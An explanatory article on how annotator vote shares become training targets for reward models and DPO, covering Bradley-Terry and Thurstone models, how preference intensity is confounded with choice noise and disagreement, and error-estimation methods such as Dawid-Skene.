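# Annotator disagreement and preference intensity as training targets

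## How does a share of votes become a training target?

Developers of AI chatbots first train a language model to predict text, then train it to give responses that people like. Much of the data for the second stage comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person called an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one.

Suppose four annotators compare responses A and B, and three prefer A. A's vote share, the fraction of annotators who prefer it, is 0.75. Developers can keep only the winner, which gives a hard label of 1 for A and 0 for B. Or they can keep the proportion, which gives a soft label, a target between 0 and 1 that is usually the vote share itself. This choice affects how far apart in quality the trained system will rate the two responses.

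Some public datasets have panels of about this size. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that three to five annotators scored each pair of responses in HelpSteer2. Comparisons are popular because people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training.

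### From comparisons to scores

Annotators can judge only a tiny part of what a chatbot might write, so developers use their comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a score. They usually build it from a language model, replacing the output layer that predicts words with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

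The annotators never gave any scores, only choices, so the developer needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from their match results. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses, and Δ for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The model then states:

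P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1.10 gives 75 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

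Training then searches for scores that make the observed choices probable. The standard measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single vote for A is −log σ(Δ): close to zero if the reward model already gave A a high probability, and large if it favoured B. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, write the version for a label p anywhere between 0 and 1 as:

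L(Δ) = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(Δ))

With p = 1 or p = 0 this is the ordinary loss for a hard label.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that applies the same loss directly to the language model instead of training a separate reward model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss uses the gap between two responses' scores in the same way as it used the gap between their rewards.

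### The reward gap that fits a given share

What gap does a soft label of 0.75 ask for? The slope of the loss gives the answer. As Δ grows, the first term of L changes at the rate −p(1 − σ(Δ)) and the second at the rate (1 − p)σ(Δ). Their sum simplifies to σ(Δ) − p. The slope is negative while the predicted probability lies below the label and positive once it lies above, so the loss has its one minimum where σ(Δ) = p. Solving for the gap gives

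Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

with the natural logarithm. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, so the best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the vote share. Three votes to one are odds of 3, and log 3 is 1.10. An even split has odds of 1 and a gap of 0, which amounts to scoring the two responses as equally good. A share of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.20, and a share of 0.99 gives 4.60.

The formula gives no finite gap when the vote is unanimous. With p = 1, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which keeps falling as the gap widens. For DPO, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that this drives the probability of the losing response, relative to the winning one, to zero.

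In practice, something has to stop the gap between the scores from growing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a regularisation term to the loss, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which guarantees a single finite optimum. For one unanimous pair taken alone, λ = 0.1 yields a gap of about 2.1 and λ = 0.01 a gap of about 3.9. The four annotators are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of λ.

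The size of the gap matters because the next stage of training uses it. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β). For a gap of log 3, that factor is 3 when β is 1 and 3^10, about 59,000, when β is 0.1. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the finished chatbot.

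### Separate votes, shares and majorities

A developer need not compute the share at all. If the four votes go into the training data as four separate examples, three with the label 1 and one with the label 0, their total loss is

−3 · log σ(Δ) − log(1 − σ(Δ))

which is exactly four times L(Δ) with p = 0.75. A constant factor does not move a minimum, so the best gap is again 1.10. The one practical difference lies in the weighting: a pair with five votes counts five times when the votes enter separately and once when the developer averages them first, which can matter if the reward model cannot fit every pair.

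Liu and colleagues prove a more general version. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so any two labelling schemes whose labels average out to the true population share have the same expected loss. In finite data, finer labels such as soft labels carry less random variation than single votes. Liu and colleagues also show that a standard measure of how easily a class of models can fit noise is no larger with finer labels than with single votes.

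Majority labels discard the margin of the vote. Three votes to one and four votes to none both become a 1, and the loss then pushes the score gap upward without limit in both cases. A two-two tie has no majority label. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that typical datasets nonetheless collapse several annotators' votes into one majority decision, and that several prominent systems were trained only on such binary labels. They find this surprising, since under the Bradley-Terry model the vote fraction shows how small the score gap is.

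### When each pair has only one vote

Many large datasets never had vote shares. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries, each conversation has one participant, so no two people rate the same item. According to *Whose Gold?*, few datasets have several annotators per pair and record each annotator's answer.

Responses also rarely appear in more than one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. There, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared only once, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward model instead computes the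 score from features of the text, much as an analyst might rate a new sports team from its budget and players before it has played.

A vote share can still affect training through those features. Suppose a hundred people each judge a different pair of answers, one short and one long, and 75 of them choose the short answer. If the reward model picks up no other difference between the pairs, the hundred votes have the same effect as a hundred votes on a single pair, and the best reward gap between short and long is again 1.10. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about strength of preference. A binary choice shows only which answer is preferred, so standard RLHF has to learn how strongly it is preferred entirely by generalising between comparisons.

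The implied share therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as alike. If the network tells every pair apart and trains for long enough, each of the hundred votes acts as a unanimous panel of one, and the network can widen every gap indefinitely. Developers usually train on each comparison only once, which limits such memorising. The opposite failure, treating different pairs as alike, is harder to see. For example, everybody might prefer the short answer on 75 of the prompts, where the question was simple, and the long one on the other 25. A reward model that misses the difference between the prompts will still settle on a gap of 1.10, even though a panel would have agreed on every pair. With one vote per pair, nothing in the data distinguishes this case from real division over each pair.

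### How coarse a share of four is

Four votes can produce only five different shares, and which one appears depends heavily on chance. Suppose exactly 75% of all possible annotators prefer A, and a developer draws four of them at random.

| Votes for A | Vote share | Best-fitting reward gap | Probability if the true share is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | no finite value | 32% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 42% |
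| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.00 | no finite value | 0.4% |

The panel reports the true share less than half the time. In 32 per cent of draws it is unanimous for A, and in 26 per cent A ties or loses. The typical error (the standard deviation of the observed share) is about 22 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take 75 annotators per pair. A panel of four drawn from a population split exactly in half will be unanimous, for one side or the other, one time in eight.

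Sampling error from small panels does less damage when a model trains on many pairs, because the errors average out. Halpern and colleagues, who train on squared error, prove that a small panel adds the same amount to every candidate model's expected loss, so the best model still has the lowest expected loss. The error matters more when someone treats a single pair's share as a fact about that pair, for instance by using four votes to classify it as contested or uncontested.

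A majority label omits the margin of the vote on a single pair, and averaging over many similar pairs exaggerates that margin instead of recovering it. If the true share for A is 0.75 on each pair, panels of four favour A outright 74 per cent of the time and B 5 per cent of the time. A developer who drops the ties and trains on the majorities gets a dataset in which 94 per cent of the labels favour A. The best-fitting gap is then about 2.7, more than twice the 1.10 implied by the underlying share.

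### Three quantities behind one share

Three things about annotators affect the vote share, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) offers a notation that separates them. Each annotator i has a private value for each response, u_i(A) and u_i(B). When the annotator chooses, random noise shifts each value, and the annotator picks the response whose shifted value is higher. In a large panel, the vote share for A is the average of the annotators' probabilities of picking A.

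Preference intensity is how much better one person finds one response than the other, given by the size of the difference between u_i(A) and u_i(B). Disagreement exists within a group when u_i(A) is higher than u_i(B) for some people and lower for others, whether their preferences are strong or weak. Choice noise is the variation in one person's answers when they are asked the same question again, modeled by the random disturbance. It includes slips and lapses of attention, as well as wavering between two responses that seem nearly equal.

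A share of 0.75 can come from annotators who all lean mildly towards A and waver, from a population in which three quarters firmly want A and one quarter firmly wants B, or from people who all prefer A but sometimes choose B by mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula does not determine which explanation is correct. Sun and colleagues derive it from annotators who never waver but whose fixed biases differ from person to person, so the share measures how people differ. They point out that one can equally derive it by placing all the randomness in the act of comparison, in which case the share measures how unsteadily people choose.

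Both derivations produce a gap between two scores, which later stages of training treat as a difference in quality. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observe that a Bradley-Terry reward model can express disagreement only by shrinking this gap. A population in firm conflict and one that barely cares can therefore produce the same small gap. Any use of vote shares as soft labels thus depends on whether the loss treats the share as a measure of intensity, disagreement or choice noise, and on whether the votes actually measure that quantity.

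## What does a 75 per cent vote share say about how much people care?

Developers who train on vote shares treat a larger majority as evidence of a larger difference in quality. Psychologists worked out the reasoning for this in the 1920s, while looking for ways to measure sensations and opinions that instruments can't. The reasoning is sound if their assumptions hold.

### The case for reading a share as intensity

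Suppose a person repeatedly lifts two weights and says which is heavier. They are right every time if one weighs twice as much as the other, but often wrong if the weights differ by 1 per cent. The error rate indicates how different the two weights feel, so the experimenter doesn't have to ask for a numerical rating.

The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone extended this method to things that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of offences. His 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* assumes that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it. The impressions scatter around a typical value v, and Thurstone called the width of the scatter, s, the discriminal dispersion. The person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions of two items follow normal curves and vary independently, then

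v1 − v2 = x · √(s1² + s2²)

where x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of choices for item 1. A share of 50 per cent gives an x of 0, a share of 75 per cent gives 0.67 and a share of 90 per cent gives 1.28. With both dispersions equal to 1, the items in these three cases lie 0, 0.95 and 1.81 units apart.

The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the relative chances of picking one of two options do not depend on which other options are available. Odds therefore multiply. Someone who picks A over B and B over C, each with odds of 3 to 1, will pick A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time. This means log-odds add up like distances along a line (1.10 plus 1.10 makes 2.20).

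The economist Gérard Debreu had shown a year earlier that the argument does not depend on a particular curve. If one person's choice frequencies vary smoothly enough and are consistent with one another, there is a utility scale on which the person picks A over B more often than C over D exactly when the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. Only the zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), a paper on decision support, still justifies the Bradley-Terry model on similar grounds: a larger difference in value makes a choice more likely, and the difference represents intensity of preference.

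Suppose all the annotators who compare responses for chatbot training agree on how good each response is but make random mistakes, with the same amount of noise in every comparison. They will then make fewer mistakes when the responses differ more in quality, so a 55 per cent vote share indicates a slight difference and a 95 per cent share a large one. Under these assumptions, training with the cross-entropy loss recovers the correct size of the difference.

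Thurstone did not assume equal noise. An older rule in psychology held that differences which people notice equally often are equal. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, gives a counterexample with three specimens of increasing excellence, A, B and C, whose dispersions grow by half at each step, for example 2, 3 and 4.5. B lies 2 units above A, and C lies 3 units above B. People prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71 per cent of the time, although the step from B to C is 50 per cent larger. *The Measurement of Value*, his later account of the work, describes the dispersion as a sign of how ambiguous or stable an item seems to people.

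Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) that his law of comparative judgment applies best to a single observer who judges each pair several hundred times. Applying it to a group of annotators who each judge once requires further assumptions. His *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) proposed a criterion for deciding whether a dataset permits the simplest version of the law, with one dispersion for all items, or requires a separate dispersion for each. Standard reward modelling uses the simplest version without such a check.

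### One person's share depends on the gap and the noise

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 as

P = σ((r1 − r2) / q)

where r1 − r2 is the gap between the values of the two responses and q is the scale of the choice noise, which may vary from prompt to prompt. Someone with a gap of 1.10 and a noise scale of 1 picks response 1 in 75 per cent of cases. So does someone with a gap of 2.20 and a noise scale of 2, or a gap of 11 and a noise scale of 10. Doubling both numbers changes nothing, so no quantity of votes can separate a mild preference that a person expresses steadily from a strong one that the person expresses erratically.

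Bradley-Terry training and DPO use one noise scale for every comparison, so differences in noise become differences in reward. An annotator who struggles to check two long proofs may pick the correct one only 60 per cent of the time, even if they care a great deal about correctness. The same annotator may pick the friendlier of two greetings 90 per cent of the time. Training fits a reward gap of 0.41 for the proofs and 2.20 for the greetings.

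The ratio can be just as misleading when nobody is in doubt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements. One only corrects an obvious spelling error, while the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Nearly 100 per cent of people would choose the better response in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same value. For the spelling error, the gap between the two versions is small, but there is almost no noise because people can see at once which is better, however little they care.

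A bigger panel would not solve this, because even a perfectly measured share would give only the ratio of gap to noise. Shares near 100 per cent are also hard to tell apart. A hundred annotators will be unanimous 37 per cent of the time if the true share is 99 per cent, and 90 per cent of the time if it is 99.9 per cent.

The mistake matters because training cannot improve every response at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run, and 27 ended with a higher loss than they started with. They illustrate the trade-off with two candidate models. The first corrects the medical error, which is worth 100 units to the developer. The second polishes two other answers, worth 0.2 units each, and wins two of the three comparisons.

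Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from such wins and losses. Two developers could agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparison data would be identical but they would want different models, so an algorithm given only that data could not find the best model for both. The proof concerns one developer's preferences at a time, so the difficulty does not come from disagreement between annotators. It also assumes choices without noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, noisy choices would contain more information, but Whitfill and Slocum answer that nobody can work out a frequency from one vote per pair.

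Information from outside the votes can sometimes determine the noise scale, q. Khorasani and colleagues study a model that subtracts a known margin, in units of reward, from each reward gap before dividing by q. They prove that the margins determine q unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin is the difference between two responses' numbers. For example, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C match the numbers 2, 1 and 0, so the margins could be part of the rewards, and q stays unknown. If the margin for A over C were 1 instead, no such numbers would exist, and the margins would determine q. The proof assumes the model's scores are known, but observed choices do not provide them. It also requires several comparisons per prompt, while most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data have only one pair of responses.

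Economists face the same ambiguity when they study discrete choices, such as how people travel to work. Their standard logit model estimates the weight people give to each feature of an option, divided by the noise scale. Suppose the estimates for fare and travel time are both twice as large in one city as in another. Commuters there may care twice as much about both, or their choices may be half as noisy, and the data fit both explanations equally well. If a model lets tastes vary between people but holds the noise constant, differences in noise will appear as differences in taste. Dividing the estimate for time by the estimate for fare cancels the noise scale, which is one reason economists like to express tastes in money. Chatbot responses have no prices, so developers can't do the same unless they ask annotators how much they would pay for an improvement.

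### Four populations with the same share

Luce's axiom and Debreu's theorem both concern the choices of one person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that developers nonetheless use a single reward function for everyone, often because they cannot observe who voted. In a mixed panel, the share is still the average of people's choice probabilities:

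P = average over people of σ(u_i(A) − u_i(B))

The log-odds of the average vote share generally differ from the average of the individual gaps. Suppose half the annotators pick A 55 per cent of the time and the other half pick it 95 per cent of the time, all with a noise scale of 1. Their gaps are 0.20 and 2.94, which average 1.57. But the overall vote share is 75 per cent, so the reward model learns a gap of 1.10. This understates the average intensity by 30 per cent, even though all the annotators prefer A and are equally noisy.

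The errors are much larger when people want different things. In each of the four populations in the table below, A gets 75 per cent of the vote. A positive gap favours A, and the averages are meaningful only if one unit of utility means the same for everybody.

| Population | Annotators | Average gap | Gap the loss learns | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All have a gap of +1.10 and a noise scale of 1 | +1.10 | 1.10 | 62.5% |
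| B | 75% certain at +1, 25% certain at −1 | +0.50 | 1.10 | 100% |
| C | 75% certain at +1, 25% certain at −10 | −1.75 | 1.10 | 100% |
| D | 75% certain at +10, 25% certain at −1 | +7.25 | 1.10 | 100% |

Training pushes the chatbot towards response A equally hard in all four cases. The push is the right strength for population A, more than twice as strong as the average gap justifies for B, and less than a sixth as strong as it justifies for D. For population C the push is in the wrong direction, because a quarter of the people strongly object to response A and the rest like it only a little better than the alternative.

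The populations look alike because once a person reliably votes for one side, a stronger preference barely changes how they vote. With a noise scale of 1, raising someone's gap from 0 to 1 increases the chance of a vote for A from 50 to 73 per cent, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.003 percentage points.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) express this as hidden weights. They assume that utilities are linear in a response's features and that the feature differences between the two responses are normally distributed. Standard training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the variance of their choices. Someone who picks A 75 per cent of the time contributes a variance of 0.19 on that pair, and someone who picks it 99 per cent of the time contributes 0.01. If a person came to feel twice as strongly about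 everything, their weight would fall, and their influence on the reward model would level off instead of doubling.

The result for Population C does not depend on the unrealistic assumption that people never waver. In an example by Aouad and colleagues, 70 per cent of people have a gap of +1, 30 per cent have a gap of −M, and everyone chooses with ordinary Bradley-Terry noise. At M = 10, the average gap is −2.3, but A's share is 51.2 per cent and the learned gap is slightly positive. Raising M to 100 lowers the average gap to −29.3 but leaves the share at 51.2 per cent.

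The share is a fair guide to the average in a simpler voting model that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) recall in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each person votes for an option with a probability equal to the utility they get from it, so the number of votes is an unbiased estimate of total utility. This works because the probability rises in a straight line with utility. The logistic curve is almost straight near its middle. With a noise scale of 1, a gap of 0.2 gives a probability of about 55 per cent and a gap of 0.4 about 60 per cent. If everyone's gap is small compared with the noise, the share therefore follows the average gap closely, however much people disagree. But such shares are near 50 per cent. At the same noise scale, a share of 75 per cent requires some people to have gaps of at least 1.10, where the curve has already begun to flatten.

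Aouad and colleagues prove that the majority favours the response with the higher average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that a departure of any size is as common upwards as downwards. Symmetry does not guarantee that the vote share shows how much higher that average is. The Gaussian mixed logit, the economists' usual model of varied tastes, meets this condition, but Population C does not, because all the strong feeling is on one side. A developer who has only the 75 per cent share cannot check whether the condition holds.

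A good statistical fit also doesn't show that the reward gaps measure intensity. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that comparison data encode only the probability that one response in each pair beats the other. Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to these probabilities. The predictions can match perfectly even if nobody has any preferences. Suppose a developer takes every winning response from a "good" generator and, independently, every losing response from a "bad" one. The Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly. Each response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the good generator produces it to how often the bad one does, so the reward gaps reflect how the developer built the dataset.

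A bad fit is more informative, because it rules out a single utility with a single level of noise. Mixtures of different people generally break the rule that odds multiply. Suppose half the annotators have a gap of 2 between A and B and another of 2 between B and C, while the other half are indifferent between all three. The shares are then 69 per cent for A over B, 69 per cent for B over C and 74 per cent for A over C. The rule predicts 83 per cent for the last of these. A developer needs several comparisons among the same responses to find such a discrepancy.

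### Asking the same people twice

A developer can distinguish population A from the other three by asking annotators the same question again. Annotators in A will repeat their answer 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of the time, while those in B, C and D will always repeat it. Comparing different annotators would not reveal this, because two of them agree 62.5 per cent of the time in all four populations.

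Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general measure. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let m be one person's average over many repetitions. The variance of m across people is what they call persistent disagreement, τ. In population A everyone has m = 0.5, so τ is 0. In the other three, m is +1 for three quarters of the people and −1 for the rest, which makes τ 0.75. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

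(rate at which two people differ) − (rate at which one person's two answers differ) = τ / 2

For population A, this is 37.5 per cent minus 37.5 per cent, which is zero. For B, C and D, it is 37.5 per cent minus zero, which is half of 75 per cent.

If no annotator answers the same question twice, a 75 per cent share is compatible with every value of τ from 0 to 0.75. If two populations produce the same anonymous votes, any test that uses only those votes to distinguish them will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. The difference matters because a developer would want to average out the wavering in population A, whereas the firm division in B might justify giving different users different answers.

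A 75 per cent share can also include people who have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Suppose half the annotators firmly prefer A and the other half see no difference and toss a coin. A again gets 75 per cent, and people repeat their answers 75 per cent of the time. Repeating the question would not be enough to identify the coin-tossing, since a population of moderately inconsistent people could produce the same figures. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference, and that repeats and abstentions together determine the average preference, the persistent disagreement and the share of people without a preference. In their simulations, with 512 anonymous votes per question, a rule based on those votes alone chose the right treatment about as often as random guessing would. Only a rule that also used both repeats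 and abstentions chose reliably. They generated the data from the same model as their proofs, so the simulations confirm the theory but do not show how real annotators behave.

Two practical problems, small panels and memory, could distort the test. The simplest estimate of τ subtracts the square of the average vote from the average product of the repeated votes. If the average vote comes from only four people in population B, the estimate will be 0.56 on average instead of 0.75. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction for this. The test also assumes that people answer afresh each time. If annotators recognise the question and repeat their earlier answers, population A will look like population B. The model of Gölz and colleagues explicitly allows for a user whose repeated answers always match.

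Repeating the question cannot distinguish cases B, C and D, however many times it is asked, because in each case three quarters of the people always choose option A and one quarter always choose option B. Only a direct measure of intensity, such as a strength label or a sum of money, can distinguish them.

### How much a developer must know about the annotators

When a person's answers to the same comparison vary, asking it repeatedly can also reveal how strongly they prefer one option, provided the noise scale is known. Gölz and colleagues observe that many answers from one person to the same comparisons would determine that person's utilities, because the frequency of each choice gives P and the Bradley-Terry formula converts P into a utility gap. They also prove that with only one comparison per person, even an unlimited number of people would not always be enough to identify the option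 with the highest average utility.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many repeats are enough to rank chatbots by average utility. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same known noise scale. Let g be the smallest difference in average utility between any two chatbots. A natural method estimates the gap in utility between two chatbots for each person, cuts off estimates outside the possible range and takes the average. The cut-off introduces a bias, and the method can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/g². Better methods need only a number proportional to log(1/g), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

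One of the better methods also deals with unanimous answers, for which the log-odds are infinite. If a person picks A in W out of d repeats, it estimates the gap as

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k and H(0) = 0

with a noise scale of 1. For someone who picks A 75 per cent of the time, four repeats give an estimate of 0.96 on average and eight repeats give 1.07, against a true gap of 1.10. A single person's estimate is still very rough, but the errors mostly cancel when the developer averages over many people. Existing data fall well short of even this modest number. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three votes per user.

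The method depends on the assumption that everyone has the same noise scale. If that scale is 1, a person with a gap of 1 gives the unexpected answer 27 per cent of the time, and a person with a gap of 10 gives it about once in 22,000 answers. Repeating questions would then easily distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. In populations B, C and D, people with a gap of 1 and people with a gap of 10 are equally consistent, so anyone using the method would wrongly conclude that they care equally.

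Shirali and colleagues also assume Bradley-Terry noise for most of their results, and they ask what a developer can achieve with different amounts of information about who voted. They prove that no algorithm can learn to rank responses by average reward from anonymous votes. One of their proofs uses populations in which a few people have strong preferences and the rest are indifferent. If everyone has a gap of 1.10, the vote share is 75 per cent. If a tenth of the people have a gap of 11 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1.10, but the share drops to 55 per cent. With one person in a hundred at a gap of 110, it drops to 50.5 per cent. As fewer people hold stronger preferences, the votes look more like coin tosses, until an algorithm with a limited number of votes can only guess.

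Knowing which votes came from the same person already helps. Shirali and colleagues show that, to a good approximation, the share depends on the average gap and on how much the gaps vary between people:

P ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · (variance of the gaps)

Here σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends, and it is negative when the average gap is positive. In the earlier example, half the annotators pick A 55 per cent of the time and half pick it 95 per cent of the time. The average gap of 1.57 alone would imply a share of 83 per cent, but the variance term lowers this to 74 per cent, close to the true 75. Methods that minimise a sum of losses over individual votes, which include most methods in use, cannot estimate the variance from anonymous votes. It can be estimated from pairs of votes by the same person. The two votes can be about different responses, because a model can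 learn from many linked votes how one person's choices are related. The approximation is weakest when gaps are large and lopsided, as in population C.

With still more information, a developer can recover the average gap exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove that the unanimous votes are enough if people fall into a known number of equally common types and one person of each type votes on every pair. In the same example, the two types both pick A in 52.25 per cent of cases and both pick B in 2.25 per cent. The ratio of these is 23.2, and its logarithm, 3.14, is the sum of the two types' gaps. Dividing by two, the number of types, gives the correct average of 1.57.

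To test this, Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public dataset with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. They drew votes from all three types until the three agreed, and used the agreed answer as the label. A reward model trained on these labels ranked 93.9 per cent of test pairs in line with the average reward, compared with 89.6 per cent for a standard one trained on anonymous votes. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent.

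The method is wasteful because it discards every pair on which the types disagree, which is 45.5 per cent of cases in the two-type example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that directly trains the language model and reliably leads to the highest average reward must ignore all disagreements. Developers can keep those votes by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but they then have to train and store several models. Neither approach recovers how much people care if each person always votes the same way on a given pair. In populations B, C and D, a panel with members from both camps would never be unanimous, and a separate reward model for either camp would be trained only on unanimous votes, which any sufficiently large reward gap would fit well.

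## When annotators disagree, is it error, ambiguity or taste?

A vote can also be about a fact. If one response gives the right dose of a medicine and the other a wrong one, an annotator who picks the wrong one has made a mistake, regardless of taste. Data labelling in machine learning developed around questions like this, and its standard methods treat disagreement as error that more votes or better annotators will remove. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) searched some 31,000 records from 2020 to 2025 for a review of annotation research, and they criticise the field for a "consensus trap" in which real differences of view count as noise. For some pairs, though, disagreement is error, and the vote share then measures neither how strongly people prefer a response nor how divided their preferences are.

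### One right answer and fallible judges

Suppose that one of two responses, A or B, is correct, that each is equally likely to be, and that four annotators each identify the correct one 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another. Three choose A and one chooses B. The probability of this split is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, or 41 per cent, if A is correct, and 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent, if B is correct. The split is 16 times as likely if A is correct, so the probability that A is correct is 16/17, or 94 per cent, which is much higher than its 75 per cent share of the votes.

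A developer who uses 0.94 as the soft label instead of 0.75 trains the reward model towards a gap of 2.77 instead of 1.10. The larger gap reflects confidence about which response is correct, and would be the same whether the mistake in B was a fatal dose or a misspelt name.

Each vote multiplies the odds of the response it favours by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so opposing votes cancel and only the lead counts. A vote of 12 to 10 therefore gives A the same 94 per cent probability as a vote of 3 to 1, although A's share of the votes is only 55 per cent. A vote of 75 to 25 has the same share as 3 to 1, but makes it practically certain that A is correct. The probability also depends on the annotators' accuracy. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 3 to 1 gives A a probability of 69 per cent. For that vote, the probability equals the 75 per cent share only when accuracy is about 63 per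 cent.

The calculation fails if annotators make the same mistakes, because three people who all believe the same confidently stated falsehood provide hardly more evidence than one.

Majority voting also gives everyone equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped this assumption. They worked on patient records, where observers may contradict each other and nobody knows the true answer, and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. The method begins with the vote shares as provisional probabilities for the true labels and then alternates between two steps:

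1. Given the current probabilities, estimate how often each annotator says A when the truth is A, and how often when the truth is B.
2. Given these error rates, recalculate the probability of each true label, so that reliable annotators count for more.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the method finds that three annotators are right 60 per cent of the time and a fourth is right 95 per cent of the time. If the three choose A and the fourth chooses B, the three votes multiply the odds of A by 1.5³, or 3.4, and the single vote multiplies the odds of B by 19. B is then correct with a probability of 85 per cent, although it received 25 per cent of the votes.

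The method needs annotators who judge many of the same items. Some preference datasets come close. *Diverging Preferences* reports that 189 people annotated about 225 pairs each for MultiPref, and roughly 1,000 people annotated about 75 each for HelpSteer2.

However, the method gives a badly wrong answer on matters of taste. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ only in length, and 75 per cent of the annotators always prefer the short one while 25 per cent always prefer the long one. Because the model assumes that each pair has a true label, it fits these votes best by treating the short response as always correct, the majority as always right and the minority as always wrong. An annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, so the minority's votes for the long response count as further evidence for the short one. The estimated probability that the short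 response is correct rises to 100 per cent, as if the annotators had been unanimous.

### Items with more than one reading

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue against the assumption that every item has one correct label. They asked crowds of online workers which relation a medical sentence expresses between two marked terms. For a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everybody chose "treats". Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on a sentence saying that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would not matter otherwise, but the sentence doesn't say so. The split measures how clearly the sentence expresses the relation, and it can occur without anyone making a mistake.

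Aroyo and Welty found that longer instructions, the usual remedy for low agreement, raise agreement without improving quality, because they force annotators into choices they don't believe in. For example, one set of guidelines required annotators to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington based on a sentence about her getting away from there.

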